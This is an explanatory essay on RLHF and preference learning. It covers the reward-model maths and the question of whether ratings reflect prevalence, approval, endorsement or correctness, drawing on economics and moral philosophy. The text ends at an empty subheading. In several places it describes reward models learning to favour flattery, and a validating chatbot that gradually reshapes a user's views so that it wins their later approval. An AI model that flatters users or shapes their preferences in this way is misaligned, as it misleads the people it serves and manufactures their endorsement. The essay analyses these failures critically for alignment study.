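# When preference learning mistakes what is common or rewarded for what is endorsed

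## What preference learning is, and four things a rating can show

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for the behavior they want. For example, no program can check whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, but most people can tell which of two letters they prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the developers of most leading language models have used it since.

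Preference learning builds a general standard of good behavior from many records, each showing only that someone picked one answer over another. How well this works depends on what the picks indicate. The chosen answer may repeat familiar opinion, please the person who picked it, be one they would still defend a week later, or be true. More than one of these can apply to the same pick.

### From text prediction to a trained assistant

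*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The recipe starts with a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on a huge body of mostly web text raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. This training does not distinguish good continuations from common ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and then Italy.

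Next, the model learns to imitate answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors themselves. They then trained the model on answers to about 13,000 prompts, using the same word-prediction objective as before. After this step, a model answers the question about France instead of extending the list.

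A contractor then ranked between four and nine answers to one prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers breaks down into 36 pairs, and each pair in which one answer ranks higher yields a preference label. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts and, to save money, had a single rater judge most comparisons. They instructed raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations of the finished models.

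Labels cover only the answers that somebody has rated, so developers train a reward model to extend them to new ones. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number, a score, where it used to output words. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

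Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks the first answer over the second. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r(x,y)$, $d$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, and $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent, and a gap of 2 about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all labels, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ is the one the rater rejected.

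Only gaps between scores matter in this formula. Adding 100 to every score would change no probability, so a high score means only that raters would probably pick the answer over its rivals. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in a label is often incorrect, and merely clearer or less wrong than the alternative. The formula also uses the same $r$ for every rater, which matters when their preferences differ.

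In the last step the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and no person rates the results. The reward model supplies the scores, and reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training by trial and reward, makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

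The first term is the average score of the answers that $\pi$, the model in training, produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures on a logarithmic scale how much likelier each of $\pi$'s answers has become, and averages the results. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, so an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.05 from its score, much less than it gains if raters clearly prefer it.

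This penalty usually limits how far the model moves from a version of the base model already trained on demonstrations, though people often describe it as a penalty for moving away from the base model itself. It exists because a reward model predicts raters' judgments reliably only on text similar to what they rated. Far from such text, an optimizer can find strings that score well even though no rater would prefer them. Lambert gives the repetition of rare tokens as an example. The penalty cannot correct a preference that raters really had. If they favor flattery, an accurate reward model scores flattery highly, and an answer can flatter while staying close to ordinary text.

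Since 2022, leading developers have moved to many rounds of training, with other AI models supplying part of the preference labels. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the labels without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can often have a program check the answer and use the result as the reward. But frontier companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert.

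### What one label records

A preference dataset typically holds a prompt, two answers and a mark for the preferred one. It leaves out the rater's reasons, and usually also how much the rater knew or how tired the rater was. These unrecorded influences are a form of hidden context because they affect the rating but the reward model never receives them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes what developers commonly assume instead. They assume that for any prompt and pair of answers, there is a fixed probability that one beats the other, and that disagreement among raters is noise that averages out with enough labels.

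That still leaves open what the fixed probability is a probability *of*. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory, the idea in economics that you can learn a person's goals from their behavior. It also points out that the reward model learns from human approval, not from any true measure of how desirable an answer is. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering can reflect a person's values, an impulse, a fad or pressure from other people, and doesn't record which. For example, someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choice whether the motive is ambition or other people's expectations. Both criticisms concern the premise that preferences adequately represent human values, which *Beyond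 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) attributes to the field's dominant practice and disputes.

One label, then, might be evidence for four different claims:

- The judgment behind it is common, meaning that many people in some population share it. This is a claim about prevalence.
- The answer wins approval: people who see it tend to pick it or reward it.
- The rater would endorse the judgment, that is, stand by it after reflection with relevant information and time.
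- The judgment is correct, in the sense of being true or best justified, whoever holds it.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between the roles developers give raters. Raters can act as an extension of the designers, guessing what the designers would have said. They can provide evidence, either about a fact (correctness in the list above) or about what a community believes (prevalence). Or they can hold authority, as a representative group whose verdict counts because of who they are. Coyne places InstructGPT mainly under extension. Its developers selected raters partly for agreement with the researchers, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters'.

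The fourfold list does not fully cover the authority reading, because a vote can be binding without being evidence of anything. A developer could grant that the raters were wrong and follow them anyway. But this reading applies only if the raters represent the people affected and the developers have agreed to be bound. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim such authority for their contractors. They described a particular group doing a paid job under particular instructions, and said they were not presenting anyone involved as the right source of preferences.

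The wording of an instruction can influence which question a rater answers. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive with asking whether the output is true, given what the rater knows. Raters told only to pick the better answer must each decide which question to answer.

### The brother's debt

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My brother borrowed $4,000 two years ago, hasn't paid any of it back and has stopped answering my texts. Should I cut him off?" The first reply validates the writer, saying that they have been more than patient, that their brother's silence is an answer, and that they don't owe him another chance. The second sympathizes more briefly, points out that silence about money often comes from shame, and suggests one direct conversation about a repayment plan before deciding whether to cut him off.

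Ten raters compare the two, and seven immediately prefer the validating reply. The raters then hear the brother's side: he lost his job soon after taking the loan, has been covering part of their mother's care, and stopped replying because he could not face the subject. Four of the seven still prefer the validating reply, and the other three switch to the second reply. The three who preferred the second reply from the start still do.

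The seven first choices are good evidence about approval, at least among these raters. If the first-round labels were the only ones on this pair, the Bradley–Terry model would fit them best with a score gap of about 0.85 in favor of the validating reply, and optimization would produce more replies of that kind. The second-round labels, from the same people judging the same replies, would reverse the training signal, with a gap of about 0.4 in favor of the other reply.

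The seven choices are weak evidence that a judgment is common. Even if the ten raters were a random sample of some population, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of that population who would make the same choice runs from about 35 to 93 percent. It is also unclear which judgment the seven share. A rater may think it wrong to drop a brother over money and still pick the validating reply because it is warmer. To learn how many people think the writer should cut him off, one would have to ask them that question.

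The four who hold firm come closer to showing endorsement, because they kept their view when given a reason to change it. But someone chose the brother's side as the relevant information. If the raters also learned that he had told the same story to two earlier lenders, those who switched might switch back. Edelman and colleagues make a general version of this objection to repairing preferences by imagining the person fully informed: deciding what counts as full information is itself a value judgment, and the preferences do not supply it. Raters may also have switched because a second round of questions hinted that they should. The ten raters are also strangers to the case. The writer has to live with the decision, and nobody has collected the writer's considered judgment.

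Whether the validating reply is better advice is a separate question. The answer depends partly on facts, such as whether the brother would keep to a plan and whether his account is true, and partly on what siblings morally owe each other after a broken promise. Some philosophers hold that a moral judgment can be correct only in the sense that people would endorse it under suitable conditions. On their view, the moral part is a matter of endorsement, but the factual part is not. Six of the ten raters now favor the conversation, and all six could be mistaken about the brother. The later count doesn't automatically deserve more trust than the earlier one, either. The seven who first favored the validating reply may have sensed a pattern of exploitation in the message, and three of them may then have dismissed it because they heard a plausible story.

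### When the four coincide

For many ratings, the differences between these four things don't matter in practice. Suppose one answer to the question about France names Paris and the other names Lyon. Nearly everyone believes the answer is Paris, raters pick it, they would still pick it on reflection, and it is correct. The same is true of less trivial comparisons, such as between two summaries of a short article when one invents a quotation and the rater has the article at hand.

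Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, name three conditions under which it is reasonable to read labels as preferences with some random error: raters understand the criterion in the same way, their views are stable over time and across contexts, and the rating task captures those views without distorting them. They think many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially where one answer is clearly better than the other. The conditions are less plausible when the criterion is a word like "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another useful for deciding what to do next. A rater who takes it to mean supportive has good reason to choose the validating reply to the brother's creditor, and a rater who takes it to mean practical has good reason to choose the other, so two careful raters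 can disagree about the replies even if they agree about the family.

A label that meets these conditions is a sound measure of what raters prefer, but it is evidence of correctness only if the raters are also able to judge what is correct. A group can share a clear standard and a stable opinion and still be wrong. For example, raters who cannot read code may all prefer the tidier of two programs even though it has a bug. So the four claims tend to be true or false together when the task is simple, the raters are informed and everyone applies the same standard. If any of these three conditions fails, some of the claims can be true while others are false. Standards are widely shared in mathematics and code, where developers can also often replace the rater with an automatic check, but no such check exists for advice about a brother.

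## Choices or considered judgments: the philosophical dispute over what a person values

When no automatic check can settle which answer is better, a developer has to decide which of people's attitudes to train on. In the example of the brother's debt, some raters changed their minds when they heard the brother's side. The developer could not decide whether to train on their earlier or later judgments just by collecting more of either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats revealed preferences and ideal preferences (roughly, what people would want if they were better informed and reasoned well) as different goals for an AI system. Technical work often does not distinguish such goals. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most of them never define values and use preferences in their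 place. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether preferences can stand in for values.

### The case for choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumers that assumed nothing about what goes on in their heads. Earlier economists had started from utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, and explained purchases as attempts to get more of it. Samuelson started from the purchases, an approach later named revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes choice as the basic concept in this approach, and a preference ordering as only a formal representation of choices. The theory requires choices to be consistent: someone who buys bundle A when B was affordable should not buy B on another occasion when A is affordable. Economists later proved that purchases meeting a somewhat stronger condition are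 always consistent with maximizing some utility function. An observer can therefore derive numerical utility scores from people's behavior without asking them what they prefer.

Preference learning makes a noisy version of the same inference. The usual assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that a person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c) \propto e^{k\,U(c)}$$

where $U(c)$ is the option's value to the person, $k$ measures how reliably the person picks what they value more, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If $k$ is 0, choices are random. As $k$ grows, the most valued option wins nearly every time. With two options and $k=1$, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

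Defenders of choices point out that anyone can observe what a person picked, but it is hard to check what that person would want after reflection. They also hold that people usually know their own lives better than a planner does. The person who wrote about the brother, for example, knows decades of family history and put only two sentences of it in the message. Finally, they argue that a government or company that overrides choices in the name of people's real wishes can justify almost anything, because nobody can show that it has those wishes wrong.

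These arguments support deferring to users' choices more than to raters' choices. Respect for people's choices about their own lives is little reason to defer to a contractor's choice of the best response to a stranger's family quarrel.

The economist Robert Sugden defends choice without assuming that stable preferences lie behind it. In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden proposed judging an economy by whether people can get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. Someone who buys cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday need not have a true ranking of the two, because the criterion concerns whether both were on sale. For chatbots, this view would favor showing the writer both replies, or letting people pick among assistants with different manners. It offers no reason to optimize for an estimated score for each reply, since Sugden's argument doesn't require anyone to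 have such scores.

In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett (2023) predicts that people will use AI mostly to get more of what they already buy. The median American household devoted about 3 percent of its spending to gifts and charity, according to 2019 figures Barnett cites. Most people eat meat, even though many of them privately dislike causing animal suffering. Employers hire workers who will work for them, and Barnett expects buyers of AI to choose in the same way, so few would buy an AI devoted to ideal moral values. Barnett does not recommend this outcome, and warns that satisfying such preferences could cause suffering on a vast scale.

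Barnett also doubts that reflection would change much. In a 2024 post in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a forum thread opened in 2020, Barnett wrote that it seems like wishful thinking to assume humans would settle on something like "ideal moral values", and called morality arbitrary. If that is right, one argument for prioritizing reflective preferences fails, namely that they are closer to the moral truth. But this is no reason to prioritize choices instead, because on the same view nothing makes them right either.

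### What a choice leaves out

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that people often choose against their own preferences. *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Suppose both stay silent out of loyalty. An observer who infers preferences from choices would conclude that each wants the longer sentence, but each wants the shorter one and has acted on a rule. The observer would have to talk to them to find this out. Sen complained that the revealed preference approach leaves no room for talking as a way of learning about others, or for thinking as a way of learning about oneself.

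Even judging whether choices are consistent requires information from outside behavior. Suppose a guest takes no fruit when the bowl holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. The guest has chosen nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing, which looks inconsistent until one learns that the guest thinks it rude to take the last one. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. A defender of revealed preference can restore consistency by describing the options differently, as "the last apple" and "an apple with another left". But the new description depends on knowing the guest's manners, which the observer did not learn from the choices.

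The formula for noisy choice has a similar gap. Replacing $U$ with $-U$ and $k$ with $-k$ leaves every probability the same, because the two minus signs cancel. The data therefore fit a rater who likes validation and usually picks it, but they fit equally well a rater who hates validation and usually picks it anyway. Everyone rejects the second explanation because of what they already believe about people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a general preference for simpler explanations doesn't exclude it either.

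Albert Hirschman, another economist, focused on how preferences change. His *Against Parsimony* (1984) separates changes of taste that just happen to a person from changes the person argues for and works at, such as giving up smoking or coming to reject a prejudice. An essay in *Partisan Review* (1984) explains why a single ranking cannot represent the difference. If a person's ideals are simply among their preferences, it makes no sense to say that they fell short of an ideal by giving in to a preference, or that they are trying to bring their preferences into line with their ideals. Hirschman still wanted behavioral evidence. If someone always acts against a supposed ideal, others have reason to doubt that the person holds it, and the clearest sign that they do is an eventual change in behavior.

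Choices also conflict across settings. In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters approved a measure banning the sale of eggs from caged hens, at a time when most eggs sold in the United States came from such hens. Votes and purchases are both choices, but a system trained on one would learn something different from a system trained on the other, and a rule of following revealed preferences doesn't determine which to use.

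These objections refute the idea that choices and preferences are the same thing, or that preferences can be inferred from choices alone. They don't refute the argument from paternalism, because someone could accept that choices need interpretation and still think it safer to act on them than on a company's theory of what its users would want.

### What a person would stand by

Several philosophers have tried to explain why a considered attitude has more authority than an impulse. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished wanting something from wanting to be moved by that want. An addict can crave a drug and also wish not to act on the craving. Frankfurt called this wish a second-order desire, and called a creature that has cravings but doesn't care which of them it acts on a "wanton". Critics asked why the second-order desire should have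 more authority, since it is one more desire and the addict might disown it too. Frankfurt later answered that the questioning can stop when a person is wholehearted, meaning that further reflection would reveal no conflict. Endorsement of this kind requires no special knowledge, so the person who wrote about the brother might wholeheartedly stand by the wish to cut him off while wrongly believing that he had gambled the money away.

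In a 1977 essay, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behavior, from their true preferences, which the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were calm. He wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences, except hostile ones, such as those based on envy or sadism. This exception matters for AI because it implies that people may have preferences, even fully informed ones, that others have no duty to satisfy.

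In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt defined a rational desire as one that survives "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind, at the right moments, without any pressure from a therapist. But a desire may survive only because it became so fixed in childhood that no fact can weaken it.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton argues that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want in their actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, without realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton makes the informed self an advisor, rather than using what it would want for itself, because full information changes a person's needs.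 For example, a fully informed Lonnie would have no use for a guidebook, even though the real Lonnie may badly need one.

John Rawls wrote about judgments of justice rather than a person's own good. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), considered judgments are those people make under conditions that favor good judgment. Rawls set aside judgments made with hesitation, in anger or fear, or by someone who stands to gain from the answer. People then look for general principles that explain their considered judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either one, and they continue until the principles and judgments fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Later writers distinguished a wide version, in which people also test their views against rival moral theories and the arguments for them. Judging two chatbot replies quickly for pay falls short of either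 version.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, applied the idea to all of humanity. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky later said that developers should not attempt this with the first such AI because it is too complicated. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a forum post, recommends a related goal, a process that allows moral growth and does not lock in humanity's current mistakes. The post adds that alignment researchers are still working out how to make an advanced AI pursue any chosen goal.

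These proposals are all based on the hope that reflection leads to a definite result. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* says they care about the preferences they would endorse on reflection, and sees a moderate argument that other people who reflect would reach similar preferences.

### Does an idealized self have one answer?

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) considers what an ideal advisor would need to know to compare life in a religious farming village with life in a big city. The advisor would need to know how each life feels from the inside. If the advisor lives through them in turn, then after the city it can no longer experience the village as someone does who has known nothing else. If it instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, there is no guarantee that it would judge well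 with so many memories returning at once. Sobel also worried that an advisor with vastly greater abilities might see an ordinary life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and think it not worth continuing.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argued that people need certain traits to appreciate certain facts. A shy person and a bold one, given the same information about a career on stage, take in different things. Someone able to appreciate everything would have no particular character, or one very unlike that of the person seeking advice. Rosati asked why anyone should defer to such an adviser.

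A defender of informed desires can respond by requiring less than full information. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, and his advisor can supply it without having lived every possible life. The person with the brother could likewise learn a few facts about him without becoming someone else. This modest version works well where an obvious mistake is distorting a choice, but it gives up the claim that every question about a person's good has an answer that full information would reveal.

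Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In one experiment they discuss, students who had been given a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see why being given the mug first should more than double its value, but that doesn't show whether the higher figure is too high or the lower one too low.

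Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which one the cafeteria displays more prominently. They give Joe's double, SuperReasoner, complete information, full attention, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, but the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake. If reason doesn't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can follow the display just as Joe does without making an error. In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) likewise criticizes the idea that people have hidden, context-independent preferences that their psychology distorts.

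Defenders of reconstruction answer that they don't need to assume an inner agent. Suppose someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets every binge. Her attitudes show that she would rather eat fruit, whatever mental process produced them. On this view, purified preferences are the ones that would make a person's attitudes consistent with each other. This answer works well for the binge eater because most of her attitudes favor fruit, but it doesn't help with Joe, who regrets neither cake nor fruit.

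Infante and colleagues accept some corrections. They see no harm in treating a customer as mistaken for overpaying when energy companies sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, because the options can be ranked objectively by price. Correcting a reward model's score for an answer with an invented quotation is similar, because whether a quotation is real is a matter of fact. Scoring the tone of a condolence letter may be more like Joe's lunch, in that even a single careful rater might not have one underlying score with noise around it.

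The order of reflection can matter too. Suppose someone finds three statements plausible:

- A serious broken promise justifies cutting someone off.
- Failing to repay $4,000 is a serious broken promise.
- An unpaid debt never justifies cutting off a sibling.

Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are not. A person who considers them one at a time and rejects whatever conflicts with what they have already accepted will always reject the last one. In two of the six possible orders, the statement about siblings comes last, and the person concludes that it would be justified to cut the brother off. In the other four, the person keeps that statement and concludes the opposite. In all six, the person has considered the same three statements and ends up with consistent views.

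Rawls's method is less mechanical than this, since it lets people revise what they accepted earlier. That should remove some of the dependence on order, but nobody has shown that it removes all of it. A designer could also follow Yudkowsky and act only on conclusions that every route reaches, but in this example the routes disagree about the brother. Or one could accept that a person may reasonably reach different conclusions by different routes. Considered judgment can then still rule out some answers, such as those that rest on a false belief about gambling, even if more than one remains.

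### Ratings as judgments of fit to a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors reject both sides' assumption that an AI system should aim at someone's preferences, whether raw or refined. They point out that raters usually answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. They call the result a judgment of goodness of a kind, since an answer can be good as a summary or as tax advice without being what the rater personally wants. Someone who dislikes formal prose can still recognize a good legal letter. On this reading, the real target is a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, which a machine learns to approximate from preference labels.

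Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is a survey asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Their answers show reasonably well what they would enjoy, but are a poor guide to what they would judge acceptable overall once they considered the law and the writers' claims. Asking the same people whether the model is acceptable overall would produce a different target.

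Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for reward models. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually weigh cost against quality, and a single score may represent that well enough. It is harder to use a single score for a general assistant that helps someone with many parts of life for years. For that case, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what the person wants, admits that some choices are hard, and leaves those choices to the person. A good assistant also respects the person's values, lets them develop without manipulation, and takes other people into account. In the case of the brother's debt, this ideal would rule out a reply that makes the decision for the writer, but allow one that explains what the writer doesn't yet know and how they might find out.

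This account describes practice well where developers give raters explicit criteria, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It fits less well where raters simply pick the reply they like, as users clicking a thumbs-up often do. It also doesn't settle the dispute, because somebody has to write the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of a good assistant's standards to society, and want everyone with a stake to negotiate and agree on it. But people can agree hastily, under pressure, or without knowing the facts, so the difference between a first reaction and a considered judgment applies to the standard too. The role itself can also be bad. A flatterer at a royal court may meet every standard of the job, but outsiders can still ask whether the job should exist.

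Judgments about a kind can also be mistaken. The same paper warns that if most raters do not notice certain forms of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments of harm will almost certainly cause harm. Those raters would be judging by the standard of harmlessness but applying it wrongly.

### When the system shapes the person who endorses

Asking people to look back on what an AI system did for them seems a natural way to find out what they endorse. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn this into a formal condition. They describe a person's preferences as a state $\theta_t$ that changes over time as the person interacts with the system. The whole history of what happened to the person, the world and the system is a trajectory $\tau$, which ends at time $T$. Reflective endorsement is the degree to which the person, judging from their final preferences $\theta_T$,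 still supports that history. The system passes if

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\,\theta_T) < \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures the person's dissatisfaction in hindsight and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most that the designers will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high when the person would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened.

The condition catches a system that satisfies impulses people later regret, but not one that changes what they regret. Suppose the writer talks to a validating chatbot for a year, breaks off contact with the brother, gradually comes to see relatives as a drain, and looks back on the break gladly. If the chatbot had instead encouraged a conversation about repayment, the writer might have been just as glad to have stayed in touch with him. Both systems would pass, because each is judged by someone whose views it helped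 shape.

Kanwal and Tran recognize the danger and add other conditions. A system should not increase people's factual errors on matters that affect what they want, and it should not set their short-term wants against their deeper values. Where it is unsure what a person wants, it should keep that person's options open. They also limit influence directly, by comparing the person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under some baseline:

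$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

$\pi$ is the system's way of acting, $\pi_0$ is the baseline, and $d$ measures the distance between the two expected preference states. $B$ caps the total influence, and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the influence at any one time. Kanwal and Tran present $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on speed, but as written it limits the size of the distance, not how fast it grows.

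A small example shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose the writer's readiness to cut people off, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.5 with no chatbot. If the validating chatbot raises it by 0.03 a month, the gap after a year is 0.36, and the twelve monthly gaps add up to 2.34, which is within a budget of 2.5. Now suppose the baseline is a wise friend, whose company would have lowered the writer's readiness by 0.01 a month. The same chatbot then produces a total gap of 3.12, which exceeds the budget. The calculation is the same in both cases, but the verdict depends on what someone thinks the writer's year should have been like. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline varies, with minimal intervention suitable in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path includes addiction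 or violence.

Staying neutral does not work either. Kanwal and Tran discuss a criterion from earlier work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences under consideration. Doing nothing always passes this test, and often few other policies do. Ordinary training methods already favor some preferences over others. In Carroll and colleagues' framework, RLHF prioritizes evaluations made after the interaction, while learning from demonstrations prioritizes earlier ones.

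A forum post, *Alignment*, suggests asking instead what the person would have wanted before a superintelligent AI existed. This stops a system from manufacturing its own approval, but it may also discount things the person has since learned, some of them perhaps with the system's help. Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment remains underdetermined until someone says which changes in a person count as improvements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that better information can explain why a person should prefer a later view to an earlier one, but that some changes of value involve no new information, so neither self is better informed.

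### Can everyone endorse a mistake?

To say which changes are improvements, one needs some idea of the goal. Suppose everyone on Earth, fully informed and after unlimited reflection, endorsed raising animals in conditions that cause them great suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether all these people could be wrong.

Moral realists, in the sense used here, hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, even at the end of reflection. (Railton also calls himself a realist, but ties a person's good to what an informed self would want.) For this kind of realist, ratings and considered judgments are both evidence about moral truth. A developer should therefore choose raters for their reliability, give weight to good arguments, and treat agreement as stronger or weaker evidence depending on how people reached it. But there is no independent way to check this evidence,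 so a developer who overrides everyone in the name of moral truth is relying on their own judgment.

Realists must also explain why anyone's moral judgments should be reliable. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection shaped human values for survival and reproduction, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched moral facts that have nothing to do with survival. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, see humanity's moral record as a reason to doubt that AI systems should follow human preferences, and their doubt does not depend on a single view of what morality is. People who reject realism can share this concern, since past societies violated standards that many of their own members accepted.

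Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever would result from a suitable procedure or standpoint. Everyone can therefore be wrong at once, but no one who has carried out the right procedure correctly can be. Some constructivists, following Kant, think that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to certain principles, so everyone's reflection should lead to the same conclusions. Others, including Street, think the result depends on the values a person starts with, so two people can reflect perfectly and still disagree. If constructivism is applied to training an AI system, the details of the procedure help determine what the right answer is. Suppose a panel leaves out the people an AI system affects. A realist would say that the panel has taken a biased measurement of the right answer, while a constructivist may say that it has followed the wrong procedure and its verdict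 therefore has no authority.

Relativists hold that a moral claim is true only relative to the standards of some person or community. The people who endorse animal suffering are right by their own standards if those standards really permit it, and wrong by standards that forbid it. A developer who accepts this view needs to say whose standards the system follows, and may need several systems or settings. Relativism does not make quick ratings correct, because a community can misapply its own standards, as a court can misread its own laws, and the majority opinion of tired raters is not the same as a community's standards. Nor does relativism require tolerance, because whether to tolerate another community's practices also depends on whose standards are applied.

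David Enoch, a realist, raised a problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005) for everyone who prefers informed attitudes to uninformed ones. People check the time on an accurate watch in good light because they want to know the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If what is good for a person depends only on the person's attitudes, Enoch asked, what are the informed attitudes more accurate about? Sobel later replied that people want things as they really are. Someone who reaches for a glass of gasoline, thinking it is gin, does not want to drink gasoline. Correcting that belief serves the desire the person already has, and no independent moral fact is needed to justify the correction.

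Sobel's reply justifies giving the brother's creditor facts. It gives less support to changes that go beyond the facts, such as making the creditor more patient or forgiving. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* includes such changes, since it appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. These changes need another justification, such as Frankfurt's second-order desires or a claim that patience is in fact better.

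Gabriel looks for an approach to AI that doesn't require philosophers to agree first. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people with widely different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. A constructivist may regard such principles as correct because of how people arrived at them. A realist can accept them as a fair settlement and still think them false, so the realist has a reason to want developers to be able to change a system's principles after everyone has agreed on them.

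## What a reward model learns from mixed ratings, and what optimization does with it

Raters will disagree whichever of people's attitudes a developer trains on, and standard training turns their disagreement into a single score for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others. The rule results from fitting the Bradley–Terry model to choices that depend on hidden context, not from a decision by developers.

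### How fitting a score becomes counting votes

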